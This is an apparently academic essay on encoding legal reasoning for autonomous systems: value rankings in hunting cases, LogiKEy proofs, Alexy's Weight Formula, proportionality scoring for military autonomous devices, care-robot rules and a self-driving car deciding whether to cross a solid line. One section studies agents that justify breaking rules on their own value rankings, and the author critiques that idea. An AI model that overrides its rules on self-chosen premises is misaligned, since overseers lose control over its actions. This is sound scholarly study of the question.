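| Case | Values for the plaintiff | Values for the defendant | Winner if certainty ranks first | Winner if productivity ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson*, hunting as sport | None | Certainty | Pierson | Pierson |
| *Pierson*, hunting as useful work | Productivity | Certainty | Pierson | Post |
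| *Keeble* | Productivity | Certainty | Hickeringill | Keeble |
| *Young* | Productivity | Certainty and productivity | Hitchens | Hitchens |

Only the ranking with productivity first matches all three decisions, and it does so only if fox hunting counts as sport. One judge in *Pierson* dissented on this point because he thought destroying foxes was useful enough for the law to encourage it. A ranking does not settle that disagreement, since the judges differed over whether hunting promoted productivity at all.

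*Keeble* is also the only case that distinguishes the two rankings. In *Truth and Consequence*, Bench-Capon (2001) argues that considering purposes gives precedents more predictive power. These cases can illustrate that claim, but they are a weak test of it because the researchers knew the outcomes when they chose the values.

The result also depends on the choice of factors. "Not caught" applies equally to Young's fish, which were behind a nearly closed net, and to a fox running across a field. Bench-Capon points out that possession could instead be a scale, from seeing an animal through chasing and wounding it to catching it. Young would have had a better case on such a scale.

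### What LogiKEy proves

LogiKEy is a method for encoding legal and ethical theories so that existing proof software can work with them. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes its intended use in autonomous systems in which a separate reasoner checks critical actions before the machine carries them out. LogiKEy uses higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties and relations as well as things, and so can be used to define other logics within it.

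In *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020) applied the method to *Pierson v. Post*. They built a logic of preferences on top of higher-order logic, then added a vocabulary of legal values, and finally encoded the facts and rules of the case. The vocabulary comes from Lomfeld, a legal philosopher. It sets freedom against security and utility against equality, and derives eight more specific principles from these four values.

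A legal rule in this system is a ranking that holds under certain conditions:

(E₁ ∧ E₂) → (A ≺ B)

If conditions E₁ and E₂ are true, value B outranks value A, written A ≺ B. For example, health may outrank freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed. A ≺ B means that for every situation in which A is respected, there is a better one in which B is respected.

The proof that Pierson should win goes roughly as follows:

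1. The fox roamed freely and was nobody's pet, so it was a wild animal.
2. For wild animals, the stability that comes with one party's possession outranks the other party's will to possess.
3. Post chased the fox, so he intended to possess it, and a ruling for him would promote will.
4. Pierson captured the fox, so he possessed it, and a ruling for him would promote stability.
5. The court must rule for one of them and not for both.
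6. So it should rule for Pierson.

Benzmüller and colleagues then wrote a theory for Post. It drops the claim that the fox roamed freely, describes Post as a professional hunter, and adds a rule that in hunting situations efficiency and will together outrank stability. The software proved that Post should win. A second tool, which searches for examples and counterexamples, confirmed that each side's assumptions were consistent.

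They also encoded *Conti v. ASPCA*, in which Conti caught a parrot that had escaped from an animal welfare charity, and the court returned it to the charity. The software proved this outcome from a rule that, for domestic animals, an owner's reliance and continuing responsibility outrank another person's possession.

The software therefore verified that each ruling follows from its premises. People supplied everything else:

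- **Facts:** Was Post a professional hunter? Bench-Capon says he was hunting for pleasure.
- **Classification:** Does a fox still roam freely with hounds close behind it?
- **Links to values:** Possession promotes stability, and the intention to possess promotes will.
- **Rankings:** For wild animals stability outranks will, but for domestic animals reliance and responsibility outrank stability.

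Benzmüller and colleagues say that their model successfully predicted the outcomes of cases. It would be more accurate to say that the model reproduced them, since its ranking for domestic animals is the one the court had announced in Chester's case. The proofs are still useful, because they show exactly which premises Pierson and Post would have to argue about. An engineer could use the same tools to find which assumptions a car's decision depends on.

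The encoding represents stability and efficiency by the same pair of basic values, security and utility, although Post's case depends on ranking one party's efficiency above the other's stability. The rules are also strict, so none can override another when they conflict. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge both limits and plan to add defeasible rules.

Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, suggest using this technology to justify the decisions of systems whose inner workings nobody can follow. A neural network would propose an action, and a symbolic program would search for legal and moral reasons that support it. They compare this to people, who often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards. But the software could justify a ruling for either hunter, so a system that is allowed to choose its own premises could probably justify most of the actions it proposes.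 Much therefore depends on their proposal that regulators define the norms against which the program checks an action.

### From rankings to numbers

A ranking shows which value matters more but not by how much. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, uses a model that can connect rankings with numbers. A designer lists some possible cases, each incompatible with the others, and ranks them from most to least preferred. An argument from P to Q is presumptively valid if Q holds in at least one of the highest-ranked cases in which P holds. One of Verheij's examples has three cases, in this order:

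1. The car drives on.
2. There is a risk of collision, and the car stops abruptly.
3. There is a risk of collision and somebody is close behind, and the car brakes carefully.

With no further information, the car should drive on. If it detects only a risk of collision, the second case is the best one remaining, so it should stop abruptly. If it also detects somebody close behind, only the third case fits, so it should brake carefully. New information changes the conclusion, but the ranking of the cases stays the same.

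A designer could easily add numbers to this model by scoring the cases 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and 1. Both sets of scores lead to the same conclusions because they put the cases in the same order. Any set of scores produces a ranking, and scores can be found to match any ranking of a finite list. But the ranking does not determine which scores are right, which matters when someone wants to trade a large gain in speed against a small loss of safety.

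Verheij developed the model for reasoning about evidence, where the numbers are probabilities. When it is applied to driving, values such as speed and safety appear only in how the cases are ordered. If a fast drive and a safe drive rank equally, the model supports either conclusion but not both together, and the car still has to choose. Somebody has to compare speed with safety before the model can be used to decide which drive is better.

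### An agent that justifies breaking a rule

Judges use purposes to decide what a rule means for somebody else. Bench-Capon and Modgil want an agent to use purposes to choose its own actions, including actions that break a rule. They represent its options as a network of states connected by actions, and label each action with the values it promotes or demotes. Promoting a value is an argument for an action, and demoting one is an argument against it. The agent then applies its ranking of the values to these arguments, as in the hunting cases.

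They illustrate this with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the grasshopper asks for food. If refusing promotes the ant's pleasure and giving saves the grasshopper's life, they argue that the ant should give, because an agent may not rank its own lesser values above more important values of others. But refusing could also promote justice, since the grasshopper knew that winter was coming, while giving would promote compassion, and the ant could then defend a refusal. If the ant enjoyed the singing all summer, the food is payment for a service, and justice supports giving. The ant can give or refuse in every version, but what it should do depends on which values each action is said to promote.

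Under teleological reduction, a court narrows the ban so that the ambulance does not break it by entering the park. Bench-Capon and Modgil instead treat the ban as still applying and the agent as having good reason to violate it. The agent may consider the penalty worth accepting, or expect the authorities to waive it. The ambulance enters the park under either approach, but if it violates the ban, its owner depends on the authorities' leniency to avoid a penalty.

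The ban serves the safety of park users, which is also the reason for letting the ambulance in. If driving across the grass puts walkers at some risk, the same value supports both staying out and going in, so ranking values cannot decide between them and the framework is deadlocked, as it was in *Young*. This will often happen with teleological reduction, because the rule's own purpose counts against applying it. The agent needs to compare a small risk to several walkers with the likely death of one patient, but Bench-Capon and Modgil leave for future work the extent to which an action promotes a value.

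A designer could avoid the deadlock by labelling one value "life" and the other "safety", then ranking life higher. That works for the ambulance, but the same ranking would let a car speed through the park whenever it predicted any chance of saving a life.

Bench-Capon and Modgil expect that several rankings of values may be morally acceptable, and think some variety among agents could be useful. In traffic, though, two cars that reach a junction with different but equally acceptable rankings might both decide they have good reason to ignore the right-of-way rule. Drivers rely on that rule because it doesn't require them to guess one another's values.

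### Several purposes at once

Many laws, including Dutch traffic law, have more than one purpose. Value-based models can represent this, but ranking the individual values is not enough. If productivity ranks above property, and property above certainty, that does not determine whether productivity outranks property and certainty together. Bench-Capon and Sartor ask whether several less important values can outweigh a more important one, and whether some values are worse to promote together than separately. Lomfeld's eight principles have 255 possible combinations, which is too many to rank sensibly by hand.

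The ranking of values may also depend on the situation. A driver may reasonably put safety well ahead of efficiency outside a school, and give efficiency more importance on an empty motorway. LogiKEy's conditional rankings can express this, but somebody has to write a rule for each condition. Purposes were supposed to help with exceptions that nobody had listed, but a list of conditional rankings has the same gaps as a list of exceptions.

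### How broadly to state a purpose

Whoever states a rule's purpose can make it as narrow or as broad as they like. If the purpose behind *Keeble* is to supply the nation's markets, it does not support Post's claim, since few people eat fox. If the purpose is to encourage socially useful activity, it supports the dissenting judge, because foxes attack farm animals. Both descriptions fit *Keeble*, but they can lead to opposite results in *Pierson*.

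Researchers have interpreted *Keeble* in different ways. Bench-Capon reads the case as ranking productivity above certainty. The LogiKEy rule that Benzmüller and colleagues wrote to reflect the case relies on Keeble's ownership of the land and Hickeringill's malice, and ranks reliance and responsibility above stability. Suppose a professional hunter loses ducks on open land because a neighbour maliciously scares them away. Bench-Capon's ranking favours the hunter, but the LogiKEy rule does not apply because the hunter doesn't own the land.

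Hafner and Berman arranged purposes in a hierarchy, which Verheij formalised. Their example is a rule that courts should decide an accident case under the law of the place where the accident happened. The rule discourages forum shopping, in which people sue wherever the law suits them best, and so promotes efficiency. In Verheij's model, applying the rule always promotes efficiency. The inference from efficiency back to the rule is only presumptive, because other measures can promote efficiency too. A broad purpose therefore gives an agent little guidance about which rule to follow or how to read it.

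The best safeguard is to use the purpose as the legal source states it. Bench-Capon does this when he prefers the productivity reading of *Keeble* to one based on land ownership. But he also adds the protection of property, which he says is implicit in all three judgments. An agent's designer would often have to infer purposes too, since many statutes don't state them.

### Where the ranking comes from

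Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest several sources for an agent's ranking of values. One program, AGATHA, searches for the theory of values that best explains a set of decided cases. Other methods start from arguments about which values matter more, or from fables and parables, which people wrote to teach particular priorities. They do not propose learning the ranking statistically from many cases. Statistical methods find common patterns, but the cases that justify breaking a rule are exceptional, and a single precedent may be enough to establish an exception.

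Precedents are usually consistent with more than one ranking of values. *Teleological arguments and theory-based dialectics* (2002) bases its model of litigation on this. Each party builds a theory that explains the same precedents and appeals to the same values, but supports the outcome that party wants. *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) also provides a way to compare conflicting precedents by their values and to debate whether a difference between cases matters. Both papers model courtroom argument well, but they are harder to apply to a car, which has no judge to choose between the competing theories.

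Courts also change their rankings. New York courts usually applied the law of the place where an accident happened, which made the outcome predictable. In 1961 a court made an exception after a plane crash, refusing on grounds of public policy to apply another state's limit on damages. In 1963, in *Babcock v. Jackson*, a New York court gave up the old approach. Two New Yorkers had had a car accident in Ontario, and the court applied New York law because New York had the greater interest in the dispute.

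Verheij models this by including only the decisions made up to a given year and, from 1963, ranking *Babcock* above the rest. The old rule follows from the cases up to 1959, and the new one from 1963 onwards. *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions* (Zheng, Grossi and Verheij, 2021) extends the analysis to show how the difficulty of a decision changes over time. These models can record a change once a court has made it, but a person has to enter the new ranking. A manufacturer would have to do the same for its cars, which would keep applying priorities that the court had rejected until the update reached them.

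## Weighing principles against each other

The New York court in *Babcock v. Jackson* compared the interests of two jurisdictions in one accident. Judges make a similar comparison, called balancing, when two principles compete. Constitutional courts do this most openly. A fixed ranking of values cannot replace balancing, because it puts the higher value first even when very little of it is at stake.

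### Principles as requirements to optimise

Dworkin said that principles have weight but said little about how a judge should measure it. In *On the Structure of Legal Principles*, Alexy (2000) develops Dworkin's distinction between rules and principles by looking at how lawyers resolve conflicts.

Suppose a school forbids pupils to leave the classroom before the bell, but orders them to leave when the fire alarm sounds. These are rules, so the school has to write an exception into one of them or declare one invalid. Principles can conflict without requiring either change. The German Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether a man could be tried when the stress might give him a stroke or heart attack. His right to life counted against holding the trial, and the state's duty to maintain a working system of criminal justice counted in favour. The court held that the right to life prevails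 where there is a clear and specific danger that the accused will die or suffer serious harm. In other circumstances, the duty to prosecute may prevail. The court declared neither principle invalid and wrote no standing exception into either.

Alexy defines principles as optimisation requirements, meaning that each must be satisfied as far as the facts allow. Two tests follow from this. A measure that restricts one principle must help another, and there must be no milder measure that would help about as much. Germany once banned products that looked like chocolate but weren't. The ban was unlawful because a clear label would have protected shoppers about equally well and restricted traders less. A machine could apply both tests without comparing the importance of trade with that of consumer protection. Balancing begins when every remaining option restricts at least one of the principles.

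The definition also makes principles look much like goals. Dworkin distinguished individual rights from collective goals, but "protect free expression" and "protect public health" have the same form if both are to be realised as far as possible. Both then resemble the value that Sileno and Zurek's agent maximises. A designer who adopts this definition can no longer assume that a duty holds regardless of what could be gained by breaking it.

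The Finnish legal philosopher Aulis Aarnio objected that a command to optimise is itself a rule, since one either finds the best balance or fails to. Alexy accepts this and distinguishes the command from the things it tells us to optimise. In a program, similarly, the instruction to maximise a function is fixed while the quantities in the function vary. Alexy also concedes that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a norm is a rule or a principle, but a programmer has to decide this for every norm, including the Dutch ban on causing danger.

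### The Weight Formula

Alexy's Law of Balancing holds that the more a decision harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. His Weight Formula expresses this as arithmetic:

W(i,j) = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Here i is the principle that a measure restricts and j is the principle that the measure serves. W(i,j) is the weight of i relative to j in this particular case. The other terms are:

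- **Interference (I):** Iᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with i, and Iⱼ is how seriously j would suffer without the measure.
- **Abstract weight (W):** Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the importance of each principle apart from the case. The right to life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. Many constitutional principles have equal abstract weights, which then cancel out.
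- **Reliability (R):** Rᵢ and Rⱼ are how certain the factual assumptions are on each side.

Interference and abstract weight each score 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious or high. Reliability scores 1 for a certain assumption, ½ for a plausible one and ¼ for one that is merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, principle i prevails and the measure is unlawful. If it is below 1, the measure stands. A result of 1 is a stalemate, in which balancing does not determine the outcome.

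The German court considered compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets a light interference with the tobacco companies' freedom to do business, and it considered the health risks of smoking serious. The result is 1/4, so the warnings were lawful.

### Two insults in a satirical magazine

Alexy's most detailed example concerns the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. *Titanic* complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the order violated its freedom of expression.

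The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference, because they might discourage the magazine from publishing similar work. It then assessed each insult separately. "Born Murderer" was part of a running joke in which the magazine had also called the German president a "born Citizen", so the harm to the officer was moderate at most. Calling a disabled man a "cripple" was humiliating, and the court considered that harm serious. Taking the abstract weights as equal and the facts as certain leaves only the interference scores:

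| Insult | Harm to free expression from the damages | Harm to the officer without them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born Murderer" | 4 | 2, perhaps 1 | 2, perhaps 4: no damages |
| "cripple" | 4 | 4 | 1: stalemate |

The court allowed damages only for the second insult. The formula is consistent with that decision but doesn't explain it, since a stalemate favours neither side. Alexy thinks the word "cripple" did more than serious harm, because it attacked the officer's dignity. For finer distinctions, he divides each of the three grades into three, which gives nine steps from 1 to 256, each double the one before. If the damages were in the middle of the serious range (128) and the insult at the top (256), the result would be ½ and the officer would win.

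We can also use the formula to infer a judgement that a court left unstated. The Constitutional Court upheld Germany's criminal ban on cannabis, although it found the legislature's belief that the ban was necessary no more than plausible. The harm to public health without the ban scores at most 4, and a reliability of ½ reduces that to 2. The interference with liberty was certain, so its score is not reduced. Since the court upheld the ban, the interference cannot have scored more than 2, and Alexy infers that it was moderate at most.

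### What the numbers add

The numbers made no difference in the *Titanic* case. "Serious" outweighs "moderate" on any scale that keeps the grades in order. They start to matter when the formula multiplies several judgements. Suppose a measure seriously interferes with a principle of light abstract weight, and dropping the measure would moderately interfere with a principle of moderate weight. The outcome then depends on the scale:

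| Scores for light, moderate, serious | First principle | Second principle | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Neither |
| 1, 10, 15 | 15 × 1 = 15 | 10 × 10 = 100 | The second |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | The first |

Each scale puts the three grades in the same order. Critics argue that legal judgements provide only this order, not the distances between grades. That makes the scale ordinal, but multiplication requires a cardinal scale, on which one interference can meaningfully be called twice as serious as another. The inference about cannabis has the same weakness. On the scale 1, 10, 15, the harm to public health scores at most 7.5, so the ban could stand only if it interfered lightly with liberty.

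Alexy replies that the real premises of the formula are judgements and that the numbers only illustrate how they fit together. He rejects fine measurement in constitutional law, where it can be hard enough to tell a light interference from a serious one. He prefers to double the score at each grade because he thinks rights become harder and harder to outweigh as an interference gets worse. A life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street, for example, would be the worst possible interference for the weakest possible reason. Scoring the nine grades from 1 to 9 and subtracting one side from the other gives freedom a weight of 8, while doubling the score at each grade and dividing gives it a weight of 256.

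This argument supports increasing steps but not doubling in particular, since a scale of 1, 3, 9 has increasing steps too. A plausible serious harm and a certain moderate one tie on Alexy's scale (4 × ½ against 2), but on the 1, 3, 9 scale the serious harm outweighs the moderate one (9 × ½ against 3). I think his reply succeeds if the formula is a checklist for judges, who can reconsider when the result looks odd. It is much less help to an engineer whose machine will act on the result.

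The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the more basic objection that no rational standards for weighing exist, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. An insult and a payment of 12,000 marks do seem to have little in common. Alexy answers that judges compare how much each matters under the constitution, which gives them a common point of view. They can give reasons for these comparisons, as the court did about the running joke.

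*On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to another critic, distinguishes a moderate belief in the rationality of balancing from radical scepticism and radical optimism. It argues that the critics' alternatives are either unconvincing or proportionality analysis under another name. *A Propósito de una fórmula pura*, which defends a rival version of the formula, uses matrices of gains and losses to argue that rational comparison is possible. Neither defence specifies how far apart the grades are.

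The Constitutional Court often avoids such comparisons when it strikes down a statute. The state of Hesse, for instance, required publishers to give its libraries a free copy of every publication. The court accepted this in general but required compensation for expensive art books with small print runs. Another law required a public announcement when somebody lost legal capacity through alcoholism or squandering money, supposedly to protect people who might do business with them. The court rejected this law as inconsistent because these were only about a tenth of all cases of lost legal capacity, and the others posed the same risk but didn't have to be announced. A program could look for such inconsistencies without scoring privacy against public trust.

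Balancing may also be possible without numbers. *Remarks on Giovanni Sartor's Paper* discusses Sartor's argument that people can reason about proportionality in quantities without using numerals. He draws on research suggesting that this ability is older than arithmetic and probably underlies it. But a program still needs an exact definition of "more important". In *Encoding Legal Balancing*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020) encoded eight definitions of what it means to prefer one state of affairs to another, for the preference logic behind their hunting cases. The strictest requires every situation of the preferred kind to be better than every situation of the other kind. Only two were suitable for combining values, and only one of those guarantees that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. A designer who avoids numbers therefore still has to choose a definition, which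 can affect the outcome, and the law doesn't settle that choice either.

### Is balancing a kind of deduction?

Alexy compares the Weight Formula with the Subsumption Formula, his deductive scheme for applying rules. Both show which premises a decision needs but don't justify them. The main difference is that the Subsumption Formula uses logic to get from the premises to the result, while the Weight Formula uses arithmetic. On this view, balancing should be no harder for a machine than applying a rule. Once somebody supplies the six judgements, the program calculates the result and applies the rule that anything above 1 is unlawful.

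Opponents object that making those judgements *is* the balancing. Nobody can look up the abstract weight of free expression in advance. Such a weight only summarises how people have decided earlier conflicts and doesn't bind anyone judging a new one. Whoever balances has to choose, within the limits of reason, which argument is stronger in the case at hand. They can set out that choice as a deduction afterwards, but "I find this argument stronger, so everyone must accept its result" is not a valid inference. The opponents therefore regard balancing as a separate form of reasoning, based on each person's right to form their own judgement.

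Both sides find the arithmetic easy and the judgements hard, but they disagree about whether the weights exist before the decision. If they do, an engineer needs good estimates of them. If they don't, a machine that calculates with stored weights is only applying somebody else's past choices to a new case. That might be acceptable, since few people would claim that a delivery robot has a right to its own judgement about free expression, but somebody would have to take responsibility for those choices.

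Schauer objected in *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text* that even rational balancing lacks the outside constraint of a written text. If a car drives at 50 km/h where the limit is 30, anyone can use the text to show that it broke the law. If the car instead weighs safety against efficiency and calculates that 50 was justified, a critic has to dispute the scores it gave to each.

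### Computing proportionality at run time

The most detailed proposal for a machine that weighs principles as it acts concerns weapons. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), international humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, follow the proportionality rule and take all feasible precautions in each attack. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

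Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write the rule as

IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is incidental harm to civilians, MA is military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio between them. This resembles the Weight Formula without abstract weight and reliability, and with p in place of 1. The law gives no figure for p, and any figure would depend on the units. If the designers doubled every harm score, they would have to double p as well.

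Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, place such a test in a larger framework, based on NATO's procedure for selecting targets. The device would:

1. list its available decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a method of delivery;
2. remove any that aim at unlawful targets;
3. predict the possible results of the rest and their probabilities;
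4. score each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians;
5. multiply the scores by the probabilities and add them up;
6. apply the legal tests and the commander's minimum goals;
7. rank whatever remains by military advantage.

The first five steps could use machine learning. The legal tests would use explicit logic, so that investigators could later see why an attack had passed them.

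An example with invented scores shows how the tests interact. Suppose the target is a radio mast, p is 0.5 and the commander requires an advantage of at least 6.

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile by day | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Missile by night | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Small charge by night | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The daytime missile is disproportionate, and the small charge achieves too little to pass the commander's test. The night missile passes both tests. But the law also requires attackers to minimise harm, which the framework represents by keeping only the option with the best ratio of all the options. That option is the small charge, so nothing passes every test, and the framework would wrongly conclude that no lawful attack could meet the goals. Minimising harm only among the options that pass the other tests would solve the problem. The error at least prevents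 a lawful attack rather than permitting an unlawful one.

The 2023 paper has a more worrying misprint in its restatement of the proportionality test in terms of civilian well-being. The inequality points the wrong way, so an attack can fail the test for having too much military advantage. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, but a program would run the misprinted version without reporting an error.

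Zurek and colleagues consider the fourth step, scoring the results, the main technical and moral challenge. Any commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside, and the law allows reasonable commanders to disagree. The scores could come from a formula or from a model trained on examples that people have scored. In both cases, people do much of the weighing before the device is switched on, and the device mostly calculates at run time.

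Uncertainty also makes weighing difficult. A one-in-ten chance of killing 50 people has the same expected harm as the certain death of five, but a commander may not regard them as equal. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) discusses how to include such uncertainty in the evaluation. Alexy's reliability term would be dangerous here, because if the device could not detect whether a building was occupied, low reliability would reduce the weight given to the people who might be inside.

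People could also share the assessment with the machine. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI adviser assessing proportionality together. When the AI's authority is increased cautiously, the proportionality score stays just above zero. In another result, military advantage falls far below zero because the model makes advantage depend partly on authority. In law, the advantage of destroying a radio mast doesn't depend on who assessed it, so these scores are a doubtful guide to whether an attack is lawful.

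American policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Zurek and colleagues allow for this, since a commander could delegate some tests and keep others, and would remain legally responsible either way.

### Settling the weighing in advance

Designers can also do the balancing themselves and give the machine only the results. According to Alexy's Collision Law, if one principle takes priority over another under conditions C, and it then requires the result R, there is a valid rule C → R. In the case of the sick defendant, C is a clear and specific danger to his life or health, and R is that the trial may not take place. Each act of balancing thus produces a rule that a machine can apply by ordinary deduction.

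A procedure developed for care robots uses this idea before the robot meets its first user. Engineers, lawyers, carers and future users work through five stages:

1. They list the principles that matter for the task, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. They match these to the robot's abilities and write simple rules.
3. They look for ways in which each rule could damage a principle.
4. They resolve conflicts, where they can, by adding exceptions.
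5. They check the new rule for further problems and repeat the process if they find any.

Take a robot that helps people to get dressed. Out of respect for the user's autonomy, the first rule is that it opens the curtains when asked. But this could expose an undressed person to the street, so the group adds an exception to protect privacy. A refusal might then cause severe distress, so they add an exception to the exception:

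| Situation when the user asks | Principle that prevails | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Autonomy | Opens the curtains |
| Undressed | Privacy | Keeps them closed and explains why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Avoiding harm | Opens them |

The robot needs no scores or weights, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can point to the line that produced it. But the robot must recognise when a person is undressed or highly distressed, and it has only two choices. Alexy requires the mildest adequate measure, so the group should ask whether the robot could first hand a distressed user a dressing gown, which would also protect their privacy.

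The list of exceptions is never complete. For example, the robot still refuses to open the curtains for an undressed user when it is dark outside and the lights are off, even though nobody can see in. The group could add that case too, but they have to stop at some point, and the suggested point is when further refinement no longer increases their confidence in the rule. They may decide that comfort matters more than privacy in some situation, but they cannot waive a user's statutory rights.

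Even a good list of exceptions loses information about degree. If the robot's software counts a man as undressed because he has one sock off, it will keep the curtains closed against his wishes. A run-time calculation could take into account how little privacy was at stake, but only if someone had given it a sensible way to score partial undress.

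## What each mode requires of an agent: one traffic case worked three ways

A self-driving car is standing behind a stopped lorry on a road with one lane in each direction. The car may not cross the solid line between the lanes, but the road ahead seems clear. Crossing the line to pass the lorry is Prakken's example of illegal but socially acceptable driving. Researchers have tended to overlook ordinary situations like this one. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out that most ethical models for automated driving deal with rare crashes, and few with routine decisions such as how to overtake a cyclist.

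### Applying the rules

To apply rules to the lorry, the car needs a ranked set of rules and a description of the scene in the rules' own terms. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) gives an example of such a description in RoTRA, a program that advises a car on the UK Highway Code. The car sends RoTRA a context ("standard" or "emergency"), a list of beliefs (such as that visibility is seriously reduced) and a list of intentions. A rule applies if its context matches the car's and the car has all the beliefs and intentions the rule mentions. RoTRA then returns the actions attached to every applicable rule, labelled "must" where the Code has legal backing and "should" where it doesn't.

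For the lorry, the reasoning is short:

1. The car intends to pass the lorry, so it would have to cross the line.
2. A rule forbids crossing a solid line.
3. No official is directing traffic, and no listed exception applies.
4. So the car may not cross, and it waits.

The third step is the weakest, because it depends on which exceptions somebody has listed. German courts have added one for passing a parked vehicle safely. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) considers an American-style rule that bans crossing into the oncoming lane except to avoid an obstruction, and would let a car treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when this is reasonably safe. The answer for the same street can therefore differ between countries.

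In the Netherlands, the general ban on impeding traffic adds a further difficulty, because the rules don't settle whether a car that waits behind the lorry breaks it. The car makes the obstruction longer for everybody behind it, but one could also say that only the lorry is impeding traffic.

The car could also misclassify the lorry, which may have broken down, be unloading, or have stopped to let somebody cross in front of it. If the car treats a lorry that is giving way to a pedestrian as an obstruction, it may pass the lorry and hit the pedestrian.

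### Reasoning from duties

D'Amato and colleagues derive a short list of ranked duties from American law. The car owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person in order to help another. It may break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid an imminent collision, and only if there is no lawful way to avoid it, obeying would do greater harm, and nobody else is put at risk. Otherwise it must obey. To apply these duties, the car needs to know who is nearby and whether any of them is in danger:

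1. The car owes care to oncoming drivers, to anybody near the lorry and to the people behind.
2. It is standing still, so no collision is imminent.
3. It therefore has no ground for breaking the rule about the line, and it waits.

The car waits again, but now because saving time is not the kind of reason that can justify breaking an explicit rule, whereas a car that only applies rules waits because it has found no exception.

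Hooker and Kim's generalisation test would probably let the car pass, just as it would let a pedestrian cross an empty road at a red light. The car waits only if its designer makes obeying traffic law a separate duty.

Another weakness of duties that are mainly prohibitions is that a stationary car violates hardly any of them, so it could wait behind an abandoned lorry all night. Stopping can also be dangerous. In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, Smith imagines a car that stops for a small branch on a highway because it may not cross a double yellow line, and the human drivers behind crash into it.

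### Reasoning from purposes

Bench-Capon and Modgil work through almost the same case using the two purposes of traffic law, which they call safety and progress. Their car approaches a stationary obstacle. It can continue, slow down, stop, change lanes or mount the pavement, and so can any oncoming vehicle, which makes 25 combinations. The car checks how each combination affects the progress and safety of both vehicles and the safety of pedestrians. If a vehicle is coming and can stop safely, the car's options are as follows:

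- **Continue or slow down:** the car hits the obstacle.
- **Stop:** the car loses only its own progress.
- **Change lanes:** there is a head-on collision if the other driver continues or merely slows down. If the other driver stops, only that driver's progress suffers.
- **Mount the pavement:** the car puts pedestrians at risk.

Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most drivers to stop in this situation. If nothing is coming, however, changing lanes reduces neither progress nor safety, so the car should pass. How it ranks the two values makes no difference, because passing serves each at least as well as waiting does. The answer depends entirely on the forecast that the road will stay clear.

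Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, show how a similar choice looks inside a vehicle's controller. The controller chooses the steering that minimises a cost:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its planned path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are the weights on the two parts. The first part keeps the car on its path and the second keeps the steering smooth. The designer can add a traffic rule as a hard constraint or as a soft one, which the car may violate with a penalty.

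In the simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. When the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car brakes and stays where it is. When the boundary is a soft constraint with a low penalty for crossing, as in a passing zone, the car goes round the obstacle, but only if nothing is coming, because it still has to avoid collisions.

Suppose the car is penalised 60 points for crossing the line and 2 points for each second of delay. It will cross if it expects to wait more than 30 seconds. If the penalty for crossing is 600 points, it will wait for up to five minutes. Traffic law doesn't determine which penalty is right.

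Neither model includes the reason for the line. The road authority may have painted it because of a concealed driveway that the car's sensors can't detect. A lawyer arguing from purpose would start with the reason for the line, and could then argue that the ban does not extend to an empty road with a clear view. A car that only adds up numerical penalties does not determine whether the ban covers its case.

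### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows what happens when one fact changes. The assumed rule base has no exception for parked vehicles or obstructions, and the list of duties comes from D'Amato and colleagues.

| Situation | Rules | Duties | Purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Wait | Wait | Pass |
| Hidden bend ahead | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Officer waves the car past | Pass | Pass with care | Pass |
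| Injured passenger | Wait, unless the rules include necessity | Wait | Pass |

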